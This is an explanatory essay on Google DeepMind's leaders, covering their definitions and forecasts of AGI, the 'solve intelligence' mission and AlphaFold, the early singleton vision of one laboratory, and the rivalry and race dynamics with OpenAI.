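# Google DeepMind's leaders on solving intelligence first and on the dangers of racing to AGI

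## Who leads Google DeepMind, and what do they mean by AGI and a race?

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. It is based in London, has about 6,000 employees, and develops Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot and the AI features of its search engine. It is one of a handful of frontier labs, developers whose AI models are among the most capable. Its main rivals are OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies.

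DeepMind's founders set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full mental range of a person, when few investors took the idea seriously. Demis Hassabis, the best known of them, also feared what would happen once other companies recognized the technology's potential. He told an audience at Stanford University in May 2026 that he had worried about a race ten and fifteen years earlier, according to a transcript published for Stanford's business school (McDowell, 2026). That race is now under way. Google is one of the leading competitors, and its AI leaders are among those warning about it.

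Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in November 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, and named the result Google DeepMind. On 5 August 2026, Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of the laboratory.

### The people

Hassabis, born in London in 1976, was a junior chess master and video game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes. He was DeepMind's chief executive until August 2026, when he and Pichai told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.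 Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for the big picture as AGI came close. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the change in the context of delayed models and a series of senior departures.

Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory. He has worked there for more than 13 years, started its deep learning team and was most recently its chief technology officer. He is a senior vice president rather than chief executive, and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. He oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, with Hassabis as an adviser. In the same message, Pichai told staff that Google had to accelerate its AI work and that there had never been a more important moment to shape the future of AGI. Hassabis was responsible for both until August, when Kavukcuoglu took over the work of accelerating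 AI and left Hassabis to focus on shaping AGI's future. Since then, Hassabis has spoken about racing as someone who has influence over Gemini but no longer directly runs it.

Shane Legg, a New Zealander, is Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. TIME reported in a 2023 profile that the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, and that Legg came up with it independently in 2002 and popularised it with Ben Goertzel, his former boss. Legg has also led DeepMind's technical safety work on AGI, which is meant to make powerful systems behave as their makers intend.

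Suleyman, the third founder, announced in December 2019 that he was leaving DeepMind for a policy post at Google. He now works on AI at Microsoft, a competitor.

Sergey Brin founded Google with Larry Page. Google's *Featured authors* page lists James Manyika as senior vice president for research, labs, technology and society, and he often speaks for the company on how AI will affect the world. Manyika, Legg and Hassabis lead the DeepMind Institute, which opened on 16 September 2026. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, described it as a forum for Google researchers and outsiders.

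### What counts as AGI

There is no agreed test for AGI, and even inside Google DeepMind the term has had more than one meaning. Hassabis uses it for a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, so a model that writes better software than most engineers would still fall short if it could not do what the most original human minds have done. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

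DeepMind has also published a less demanding definition of AGI. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a post on the company's website, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), including Legg, defined it as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, rather than all of them.

Legg deals with the gap by splitting the term into minimal and full AGI, as The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony, and artificial superintelligence goes beyond that. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean something at or near Legg's full AGI, so a reader who compares the two men's statements without adjusting for this will misread both.

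Suppose a company builds an agent that can do nearly all the work of an ordinary office but has never had a deep scientific idea. Legg could call it minimal AGI, but Hassabis would not call it AGI. OpenAI might fairly announce that AGI had arrived, because it has defined AGI as the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

A dispute like this broke out in September 2026. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Within a week, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had declared that AGI was here, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Legg disagreed with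 both of them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed his reply from an article in the *Financial Times*, in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

Legg judged Astra by OpenAI's definition of AGI rather than DeepMind's stricter one. He said Astra could do some impressive things but, in his view, did not yet meet OpenAI's own standard. So two leaders can disagree about whether AGI has arrived because they define it differently, but they can also disagree while using the same definition, since nobody has an accepted way to measure "most economically valuable cognitive work". They also have different incentives. OpenAI, which trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, gains prestige if it has built AGI, while a DeepMind founder has an obvious reason to doubt that a rival got there first. None of this shows that any of them is wrong, but a claim that AGI has or has not arrived tells readers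 little unless the speaker specifies the threshold.

### When they expect it

At Stanford in May 2026, Hassabis predicted AGI in about 2030, give or take a year. In an interview the same month for Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he still broadly expected it around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible, because he had grown more confident that the industry had found the right technical path.

Legg gave minimal AGI, the lower threshold, a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. He made both forecasts in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, which Google DeepMind published on 11 December 2025 as *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. He repeated the 50% estimate in September 2026 when he rejected the claims about Astra.

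Hassabis's forecast for full AGI is earlier than Legg's, although Legg's date for minimal AGI comes before both. If minimal AGI arrives around the start of 2028 and full AGI follows three to six years later, Legg's December 2025 forecast puts full AGI between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis's May 2026 forecast puts a comparable system at about 2030, give or take a year, so the two ranges overlap only at 2031.

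Hassabis and Legg have spent their careers on the problem and can see unreleased models, which gives their forecasts an advantage over those of outside commentators. But they also help run a company that benefits when people believe AGI is near. At Stanford, Hassabis complained that some of his peers were far too certain in public, and suggested that motives such as raising money might lie behind some of their messaging. He has also chosen his own words for effect. He told Axios that he had said humanity stood in the foothills of the singularity, by which he means the new era that AGI would open, because the phrase was a "little bit provocative" and he wanted governments and economists to prepare. His date for AGI is a separate claim, and may well be his honest best guess. He moved it slightly closer in May 2026, when he began to treat 2029 as possible, while Legg's 50% estimate stayed the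 same from December 2025 to September 2026.

In 2023 Legg told TIME there was a 70% chance that he and others would have worked out by 2028 how to make powerful AI behave as intended. He has also given even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, so his 2023 estimate left a 30% chance that the means of controlling such systems would not be ready by then. That overlap is a large part of why the speed of development matters to him and to Hassabis. The DeepMind Institute opened with an essay by Legg, Hassabis and Manyika that also treats AGI as near and calls for urgent work on what it will mean for humanity.

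### What racing means

In a race dynamic, each developer speeds up because the others do, even if none of them wants to. If Google expects OpenAI to release a strong model in March, Google has a reason to release its own in February, and OpenAI, on hearing this, has a reason to aim for January. At Stanford, Hassabis described two such races, one between companies, which he called "pretty life or death" for them, and one between countries, chiefly the United States and China.

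A race to the bottom is a race dynamic in which developers cut safety work to avoid falling behind. In the example above, a developer could easily save the two months by cutting testing, because customers rarely see it. Hassabis compares the labs' position to a prisoners' dilemma, a puzzle in game theory in which each party does better by breaking ranks, whatever the other does, but if both break ranks, both end up worse off than if they had held back. Developers can also race without cutting safety work, for example by hiring more engineers or buying more computers while testing as carefully as before.

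Winner-take-all is the belief that whoever reaches AGI first gains a lasting and decisive advantage. The usual argument is that if an AGI can do the work of AI researchers, the company that has it can use it to build a better one, and then use that to build the next, so that a lead of a few months grows until nobody can close it. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Hassabis told Axios that all the leading labs were focused on it, but that in May 2026 they had only a "soft" form, in which coding agents made human engineers much more productive. Whether the strong form would give the first company a lasting advantage depends on how quickly rivals could follow. If they reached the same level within a few months and improved at the same rate, the first company would have a head start and some publicity, but not a decisive advantage.

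People who discuss the race often conflate three claims: that someone will be first, that being first is decisive, and that being first is worth taking risks for. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person can believe one without believing the others.

If anyone builds AGI, someone will be first almost by definition, but we can't infer from that what happens next. Even so, the dispute over Astra shows that people may not agree on when someone has won the race. By Brockman's account, OpenAI has already reached AGI, while by Legg's, nobody has.

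The winner-take-all belief is that being first to AGI is decisive. This is a prediction about technology, economics and power, and it could be false even if AGI arrives on schedule. Companies might also race hard without believing it, because whoever has the better product this year wins more customers.

The view that it is worth taking risks to build AGI first is a judgement about what to do. People who hold it usually believe that the winner will gain a great deal, that the likely alternative winners are worse, and that haste adds only a tolerable amount of danger. The belief that the winner takes all does not settle the matter, because it can also support delay. If the first AGI will shape everything that follows, then a badly made one is the worst possible outcome, and the case for taking longer is stronger when there is more to win.

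Statements by Google's leaders often address only one of these claims. 凤凰网 reported that when the institute opened, Manyika said the only race Google wanted to be in was the race to get the technology right. His remark addresses whether being first justifies taking risks. It doesn't show whether Google expects to be first or whether he thinks being first would be decisive.

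## What did "solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else" mean?

In 2010 Hassabis was trying to raise money in Britain, which had few venture capitalists. His company had no product, and his business plan was first to solve intelligence, then to use it to solve everything else. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis recalled that the plan confused people, "but we really meant it".

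Peter Thiel, an American technology investor, put in £1.4 million of DeepMind's initial £2 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in The Economist's magazine *1843*. Thiel had already said in 2009 that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the singularity taking too long to arrive. He also liked DeepMind's idea partly because few others did, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. By late 2012 he thought DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream to invest in further.

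Hassabis used "solve intelligence" to mean building AGI. He also hoped to understand the nature of intelligence on the way, and perhaps to use AGI afterwards to study consciousness, creativity and dreaming. "Everything else" meant medicine and the big questions of science, such as the nature of time and of reality. He now includes productivity and many other things, but he still tries to do his own work in science and medicine.

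### Why build the tool first?

Hassabis was interested in more scientific questions than he could tackle in one lifetime, so he set out to build a tool that would help experts in every field work faster. That plan makes sense only if the tool is general enough to serve many fields.

Hassabis (2016) explained the reasoning in a lecture at Oxford, where he admitted that step two, solving everything else, might sound fantastical but said it followed naturally from step one. DeepMind was building algorithms that learned a task from raw data, without a programmer writing in the solution, and it wanted the same algorithms to work on a wide range of tasks. He contrasted them with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov could also drive a car and speak several languages, but Deep Blue could not have played even noughts and crosses unless its programmers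 had started again from scratch. If a machine could learn as broadly as Kasparov, its makers could use it on new problems, including questions in biology, without starting again each time.

Hassabis was betting on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program observes its surroundings, builds a model of them, uses the model to predict where each possible action would lead, and takes the action that looks best for its goal. It then observes the result and repeats the cycle. Hassabis argued that a perfected version would be enough for human-level intelligence, because brains learn this way. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the monkey studies he cited found a form of reinforcement learning in the brain, which doesn't mean the brain uses nothing else.

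He also believed that a thinking machine had to be grounded in a rich stream of sensory experience. This turned out to be at least partly wrong. At Stanford he said that probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well models could learn language from the internet without acting in a real or simulated world.

More recently he has offered a theoretical case for step two. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) conjectured that a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer can efficiently model any pattern found in nature. He explained why in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, an interview with his colleague (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). He argued that most things in nature, from the behaviour of a cell to the orbit of a planet, have a stable structure that has survived over time, so there should be a pattern for a neural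 network to learn. But he does not take "everything" quite literally, since he said in the same interview that he suspected some problems would remain beyond any ordinary computer in a practical amount of time.

### From Pong to Go

DeepMind chose to start with games rather than robots, even though robots operate in the real world. Games can supply as much training data as researchers want, and researchers can run thousands of copies at once. Most games also have scores, so the team could measure small improvements toward a distant goal. Hassabis also wanted tests from outside the team, because researchers who write their own tends to favor their algorithms unintentionally. Other people had designed these games to challenge human players. The team still had to ensure that the program saw only what a player would see, since reading the game's internal workings would be cheating.

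They began with Pong, the simplest of the Atari video games. Hassabis said that for what felt like six months, but might have been two, the program could not win a point and lost 21–0 to the game's built-in opponent. The founders were taking no salary, the money was running out, and he wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, then several, then whole games. According to Google DeepMind's About page, the finished system, DQN, learned 49 Atari games from only the pixels and an instruction to maximise the score. Hassabis told his Oxford audience that after a day's practice it played Space Invaders better than any human.

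The board game Go was a much harder test because it has about 10^170 possible positions, more than there are atoms in the universe, and no computer can search them all. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and searched only those. In Seoul in 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. It also found strategies that people had missed in more than two thousand years of play. Hassabis had been waiting for a machine to produce a new idea before he turned to applying AI to science.

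A successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. In *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*, a profile for The Times Magazine, Whipple (2018) told how Murray Campbell, who had worked on Deep Blue, asked Hassabis what the program would do with chess. By Hassabis's account, it could start the morning playing at random and be superhuman by teatime. Deep Blue could not have switched from one game to another, so this was real evidence of generality, though within a narrow class of problems. Chess and Go have fixed rules, clear winners and a board that both players can see in full, and medical research has few of those advantages.

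### AlphaFold

Hassabis started the AlphaFold project as soon as he got back from Seoul. Protein folding had interested him since Cambridge, where a friend often talked about it over table football in the pub. A protein begins as a string of amino acids and folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding a single shape by experiment could take years. Hassabis calls protein folding a "root node" problem, meaning that solving it opens up new branches of research.

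He looks for three things in a problem before he tries current AI on it:

- The possible answers are too numerous to check one by one.
- There is enough data, or a good enough simulator, for a model to learn which answers are plausible.
- There is a clear quantity to maximise or minimise.

Protein folding had all three, though only just enough data. A typical protein could in theory take about 10^300 shapes. It settles into the one that minimises its free energy, which supplied the objective. For data, biologists had spent decades working out about 150,000 structures and collecting them in a public database. (Hassabis's Nobel lecture put the number at about 170,000.)

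Most people thought it would take at least another 10 to 20 years to get enough data and the right algorithms. DeepMind got round the shortage of data partly by building constraints from physics and evolution into AlphaFold's design. This was some way from the 2016 ideal of algorithms with nothing handcrafted in them. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a competition that has tested such systems every two years since 1994. Its predictions were accurate to within the width of an atom, which is what experimenters need, and the organisers declared the problem solved.

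AlphaFold needed only seconds to predict a protein's structure. Over a year, DeepMind ran it on some 200 million proteins, more than a thousand for every structure that biologists had determined. Hassabis describes these as all the proteins known to science, while the Nobel Prize fact page *Demis Hassabis* says virtually all. Because the structures are predictions rather than measurements, DeepMind published them with confidence estimates for each part.

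DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts on biosecurity and ethics, then put AlphaFold's predictions online with the European Bioinformatics Institute, free for anyone to use. Hassabis thinks they would have been hugely valuable as a trade secret. He said DeepMind released them because one organisation could have explored only a small part of what the structures made possible, and because AlphaFold had learned from public data, so it felt right to give something back to the biologists who had gathered it. The release helped most in the fields where laboratories had done the least work. Researchers working on neglected tropical diseases could go straight to looking for drugs, and plant scientists got structures for proteins that few people had studied.

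Hassabis says three million researchers in 190 countries use AlphaFold "pretty much every day". It's doubtful that so many use it daily, because the figure looks like a running total of everyone who has ever used it. In December 2024, he said more than two million had used it at some point. Three million users over several years would still be a very large number for a structural biology tool.

Isomorphic Labs is the commercial side of step two. Hassabis described its work in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026). Getting from a target to a marketable drug takes ten years on average, and about nine in ten attempts fail. A protein's shape is only a small part of what a drug designer needs to know, so Isomorphic is building further models to predict where a compound will bind to a protein and what it will do there. In February 2026 it had about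 17 drug programmes, as well as partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis. Some of its cancer drugs were in early preclinical tests, and Hassabis hoped to move towards human trials by the end of the year. AlphaFold has already changed how biologists work, but the cures are still only planned. If drug discovery becomes cheap enough, Hassabis wants profits from treatments for richer countries to fund cures for poorer ones, which Isomorphic could develop without a return.

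With AlphaFold, DeepMind also began the second step before finishing the first. It built this specialised system years before anyone could claim to have AGI. Hassabis can fairly reply that AlphaFold came out of general research, since it borrowed AlphaGo's idea of learning to guide a search too large to complete. But this supports a more modest claim than the slogan, that research towards AGI yields useful tools along the way. Hassabis has said that he would have liked AGI to stay in the laboratory longer while systems like AlphaFold delivered benefits. On that view, patients waiting for a new drug do not necessarily need AGI to come quickly.

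### How the official wording changed

Hassabis has used nearly the same words for over a decade. International Business Times reported them from a 2015 talk, when he was also calling DeepMind an Apollo programme for AI. He repeated them at Oxford in 2016 and at Stanford in 2026.

The company's written versions have varied more. Its home page in October 2014, which survives in a copy as DeepMind's *Who We Are*, gave the mission as just "Solve Intelligence". An undated profile on the careers site Escape the City adds "Use it to make the world a better place." Lifeboat Foundation's *Welcome to DeepMind* reproduces another undated text, in which the company is solving intelligence "to advance science and benefit humanity". DeepMind's sponsor entry for ACL 2020, a conference on language technology, expressed the hope of solving "thousands of problems", a narrower goal than solving everything else.

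By September 2025 a Google DeepMind careers page, *Finding humour in AI*, gave the company's mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". The words "solving intelligence" still appeared further down, in quotation marks. The About page online in November 2026 didn't include them and instead described AGI's potential to drive one of the greatest transformations in history. That page still named Hassabis as chief executive three months after he had given up the job, so the text must have been written before he stepped down.

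Over time the emphasis has moved from solving a scientific problem to acting responsibly and benefiting the public, though AGI remains the goal. Hassabis said in passing at Stanford that the company might return to the exact original statement.

### When would intelligence be solved?

The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026), a hostile review of Mallaby's book, calls AGI hypothetical and says that few serious practitioners expect it soon, naming the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Yann LeCun among the doubters. That judgement looks worse in hindsight, since by September OpenAI's president was saying he believed his company had already achieved AGI. The review also objects that AlphaFold has discovered no proteins, but AlphaFold was built to predict the shapes of known proteins.

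Sceptics have a better argument against the word "solve". A mathematician can show that an equation has been solved, but there is no agreed test for whether intelligence has been, as the quarrel over GPT-6 Astra showed. A laboratory with that goal can therefore always report progress and ask for more money. Hassabis has tried to define an end point. He told Manyika that he would want several clear examples of invention, such as new physics or a game as elegant as Go, followed by an exhaustive search for flaws. A system could clearly fail that test, but it is harder to say when one would pass, because someone has to judge how many inventions are enough and when to stop looking for flaws.

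The test also covers only the building half of step one. Hassabis wanted to understand intelligence too, and engineers can build it without understanding it. He said at Stanford that AI was advancing faster than the understanding of it.

"Everything else" is just as vague. If the technology goes well, Hassabis expects that economists will have to work out how everyone benefits and philosophers will ask what gives life purpose. Neither question has a quantity to maximise, so neither meets his third condition. AlphaFold did not have these difficulties because its target was precise from the start.

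### Does the mission imply winner-take-all?

The two-step plan doesn't require DeepMind to build AGI first. Step two could go ahead if several laboratories reached AGI within a year of one another, or if one reached it and published the method. Hassabis told Fortune that DeepMind's founders did want to be the first company to build it, but that ambition is separate from the two steps. The plan also doesn't entitle the first builder to keep the gains. Hassabis said at Stanford that it would be wrong for only a few companies or nations to benefit.

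The mission does give a reason to hurry, because if AGI would cure diseases, more people will die the longer it is delayed. Hassabis told Whipple in 2018 that he would be much more pessimistic about the world if he did not know AI was on the way, and he mentioned Alzheimer's disease and climate change. This reason applies no matter who builds AGI, so someone motivated only by it would be happy for a competent rival to finish first.

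Who finishes first matters more when the winner can choose what to do with the result. DeepMind was first to predict protein structures at atomic accuracy and could have sold access to the predictions. It gave them away, with the support of Google's executives, and Hassabis said he did not think every company would have done the same. If the first developer of AGI had a similar choice, even someone who did not want to profit from it would have reason to care which laboratory that was.

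## Why did DeepMind's founders want one laboratory to build AGI?

Hassabis initially thought that only one laboratory should try to build AGI. He hoped to bring the best AI researchers into a single team, which could work without a rival close behind and make the system safe before anyone used it. Sebastian Mallaby's biography calls this the "singleton" vision. In passages reproduced in *Book review*, Mallaby describes Hassabis imagining a group of elite scientists working on safe superintelligence in a secluded research centre. The idea was partly inspired by the Manhattan Project, which designed the first atomic bombs at a secret site in New Mexico, and by *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a gifted boy trains on a space station to command a war against aliens.

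According to Mallaby, the idea came up periodically in conversation, which suggests it was more a hope than a detailed plan. Most of the evidence is about Hassabis, so it is harder to tell how firmly Legg and Suleyman held the same view.

### The case for a single team

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI could do enormous harm if its developers release it before they understand it and can control it.
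2. Learning to control it will take time and the best researchers in the field.
3. Developers who compete to be first are under pressure to skip that work.
4. A single team with the best researchers would have no close rival, so it would not be under that pressure.
5. The team would spend the extra time on safety, and would then use AGI for everyone's benefit.

Therefore one team should build AGI, and the best researchers should join it.

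Many of the people who rejected this plan accepted its first three steps. Musk and Altman both described advanced AI as a threat to human survival before they founded OpenAI, but they disagreed with Hassabis about the last two steps.

The fourth step depends on the size of the lead. Suppose a laboratory needs two years to check an almost finished AGI. It can finish the checks and still be first if its closest rival is three years behind, but if the rival is only six months behind, the laboratory has to cut the checks short or give up the lead. Hiring most of the best people might produce a three-year lead, but only if people elsewhere can't catch up by copying published methods or buying more computers.

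The fifth step is about the character of the people in charge and the rules that bind them, and nothing earlier in the argument supports it. A team with no competitors has time to be careful, but it could use that time for something else.

The plan resembles the Manhattan Project in concentrating talent, but in other respects the comparison is discouraging. The United States started the project because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so the scientists believed they were in a race from the beginning. They did not get to decide how the government would use the weapon. Spies inside the project helped the Soviet Union test its own bomb only four years after the first American one.

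### One laboratory and one world authority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a single decision-making authority for the whole world, with nobody above it or able to challenge it. This authority, which is much larger in scope than a research project, might be a democratic world government, a dictator or an AI system.

One laboratory could build AGI without becoming a singleton of this kind. It could publish the method or hand the system over to an international organisation, or it might find that AGI was very useful but gave nobody power over states. A singleton could also arise after several companies had built AGI, if their governments then agreed to pool control. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd but shared its assumption that a "singleton" scenario offered the best chance of safe AI. As Mallaby describes the plan, Hassabis took the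 singleton to mean a single project, which did not have to lead to a single ruler.

The distinction matters less if the first developer of AGI gains a large and lasting advantage. Whoever runs the only laboratory could then control much outside it, whether or not they had wanted to. People who expect the advantage to be large therefore have to ask who will be in charge of the laboratory, while those who expect it to be small or brief can support a single laboratory without worrying much about a world authority.

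### Stopping to check the work

Hassabis thought the team might use its lead to pause before reaching AGI. Some time before the 2023 merger, Hannah Fry asked him on DeepMind's own podcast whether the company had a responsibility to pause at any point. "Potentially," he said, according to the transcript in *DeepMind*, a post of excerpts on AGI. He had always imagined a grey zone shortly before AGI in which it might be best to stop and examine the systems. Researchers would try to prove mathematically what the systems could and could not do. He wanted the world's best scientific minds to help, including mathematicians such as Terence Tao, and compared this to assembling the Avengers, Marvel's team of superheroes.

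He also had some idea of how to recognise the grey zone. An AI might come up with a truly original idea, such as a new scientific theory that held up, or find its own problem that it wanted to solve, and things would begin to feel "interesting and strange".

This commitment is more definite than a general promise to be careful, but it has gaps. The warning signs might appear only after a system was no longer safe to study, or too shortly before then to leave time for the mathematics. The outside scientists might not agree to help. If the work is as hard and urgent as Hassabis suggested, there is a good case for starting it long before the systems seem strange, because proofs about large neural networks may take many years to develop.

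The pause also shows why a single laboratory was attractive. With no rivals, Hassabis could have paused the work by telling his own staff to stop. If several laboratories are at a similar level, the others could overtake one that paused, so a useful pause needs an agreement. In a later podcast episode, according to the notes in *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he applied the idea, and the Avengers phrase, to a "CERN for AI", an international research centre for the last few years before AGI.

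### Selling to Google without giving up control

A laboratory needs a lot of money and computing power to stay ahead of every other laboratory, and by 2013 DeepMind was finding it hard to raise enough. Hassabis was not enthusiastic about joining Google, but he disliked spending his time on fundraising. Facebook offered more than Google, but *Book review* recounts that Hassabis turned it down because he thought Mark Zuckerberg did not see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

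Musk, already an investor in DeepMind, tried to stop the sale. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), his first lawsuit against OpenAI, gives his side of the story, and its claims are allegations rather than findings. Musk learned of Google's plan at the end of 2013. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind themselves, and spent an hour on a call urging Hassabis not to sell. Musk says he told Hassabis that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, should not control the future of AI. He also says he had warned Page earlier in 2013 that AI might replace humanity. By his account, Page replied that this would be the next stage of evolution and accused him of favouring his own species.

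The founders also wanted safeguards against Google, so they obtained a ban on military uses of their technology and a say over AGI. The Economist's *1843* magazine described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed before the acquisition. The agreement barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board control of the core AGI technology if DeepMind ever created it. The companies did not publish the members' names, but one of the magazine's sources said that all three founders were on the board.

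On paper this was an unusual concession. Google would own the company and pay for the research, but could not use the most valuable result however it liked. The contract had an obvious weakness, because the board's power over AGI would matter only once someone had decided that a system was AGI. Without an agreed test, a company about to earn billions from a system could call it something else, and would have a financial reason to do so. If the founders did sit on the board, they were also overseeing their own work.

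### The meeting at SpaceX

In 2015 DeepMind held a safety board meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, were among the guests who heard DeepMind's plans. Later that year Musk helped found OpenAI, and Hoffman was one of its backers.

Hassabis was furious. According to Mallaby, Hassabis had invited the two men in good faith, and they used what they heard to double-cross him. Mallaby says that people who believed in the singleton vision saw OpenAI's founding as the biblical Fall.

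Hassabis understandably felt betrayed. The board was supposed to reassure powerful outsiders that DeepMind would handle AGI responsibly, so that they would not feel they needed their own laboratories. He had opened the project to scrutiny, and Musk, who sat on the board, became a rival anyway. But Hassabis had some warning. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind and failed. According to his own complaint, he then began hosting dinners about how to counter Google, and a seat on an advisory board did not oblige him to stop.

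It is also not certain that the meeting gave Musk the idea. He and Altman were discussing a new laboratory by late May 2015 and had agreed on an outline by 24 June. If the meeting came after that, Musk already had a competing project in mind when he attended. That would strengthen Hassabis's complaint about good faith but weaken the claim that the plans Musk heard there led to OpenAI.

### How fear of DeepMind helped to start OpenAI

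Hassabis helped to alarm Musk, his future rival, about AI. Musk said in his complaint that the two met at SpaceX's factory in 2012 and discussed the greatest threats to society, and that Hassabis stressed the dangers of AI. Musk grew more worried after that conversation and came to worry about DeepMind too.

The best evidence of what OpenAI's founders thought is their own email, released through the lawsuit and OpenAI's public replies to it. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, starts with a message Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015, when Altman ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a Manhattan Project for AI, and thought he could get many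 of the top 50 or so researchers to join. He proposed that the technology belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit.

A month later Altman proposed that five people govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it was not obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

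So the first outline of OpenAI had a lot in common with the plan it was meant to counter, including the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Altman wanted to distribute the finished technology widely to give individuals more power, which he thought was the safest kind of future. But until then, a handful of rich, unelected technologists would settle the hard questions.

In November, Musk suggested calling the new laboratory "Freemind" because it would be the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, The Verge's guide to the trial exhibits. The ring is from J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, where it gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts him. Brockman had sent Musk a draft of the opening announcement, and Musk replied that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google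 and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

The two laboratories were soon bidding for the same people. On the day OpenAI launched, 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI a huge counteroffer the next day. He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had added $100,000 to every founding salary the day after the launch. OpenAI's most important recruit was Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* reports Musk's testimony that Page, Brin and Hassabis did everything they could to keep Sutskever, and that Page stopped speaking to Musk when they failed.

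By February 2016 Musk was telling Brockman and Altman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". If it won, he wrote, its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be really bad news. In an email to Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that Musk was concerned that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", that they were too, and that OpenAI existed partly to avoid one. OpenAI (2024) published the full text on its website. In his own early messages, Altman named Google, rather than Hassabis, as the developer he wanted to beat.

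Musk still had this worry after he lost hope in OpenAI. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk who later sat on OpenAI's board, wrote to him that there was little chance of a good future unless someone slowed Hassabis down. Musk doubted he could slow him down meaningfully. That December he told OpenAI's leaders that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands, and that without a dramatic change OpenAI had no chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind.

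These emails are good evidence that the fear was real, because the writers sent them privately, years before anyone sued. They are much weaker evidence that Hassabis wanted to rule anything, because the writers cited nothing he had done or said to justify their suspicion. One of Musk's public arguments was that Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. Some of the hostility was probably about Google, and some about Musk's failure to buy DeepMind. OpenAI's founders also had ordinary ambition, and found it easier to recruit people against a frightening rival.

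The courts have not settled any of this. A later version of Musk's case reached trial in Oakland in April 2026. The jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

### One laboratory means one controller

Brockman and Sutskever made the best argument against a single controller in that September 2017 email, and they directed it at Musk. OpenAI had concluded that it needed billions of dollars and was planning a for-profit company. Musk wanted to own more than half the shares and be chief executive. He told them he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, and he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of 16.

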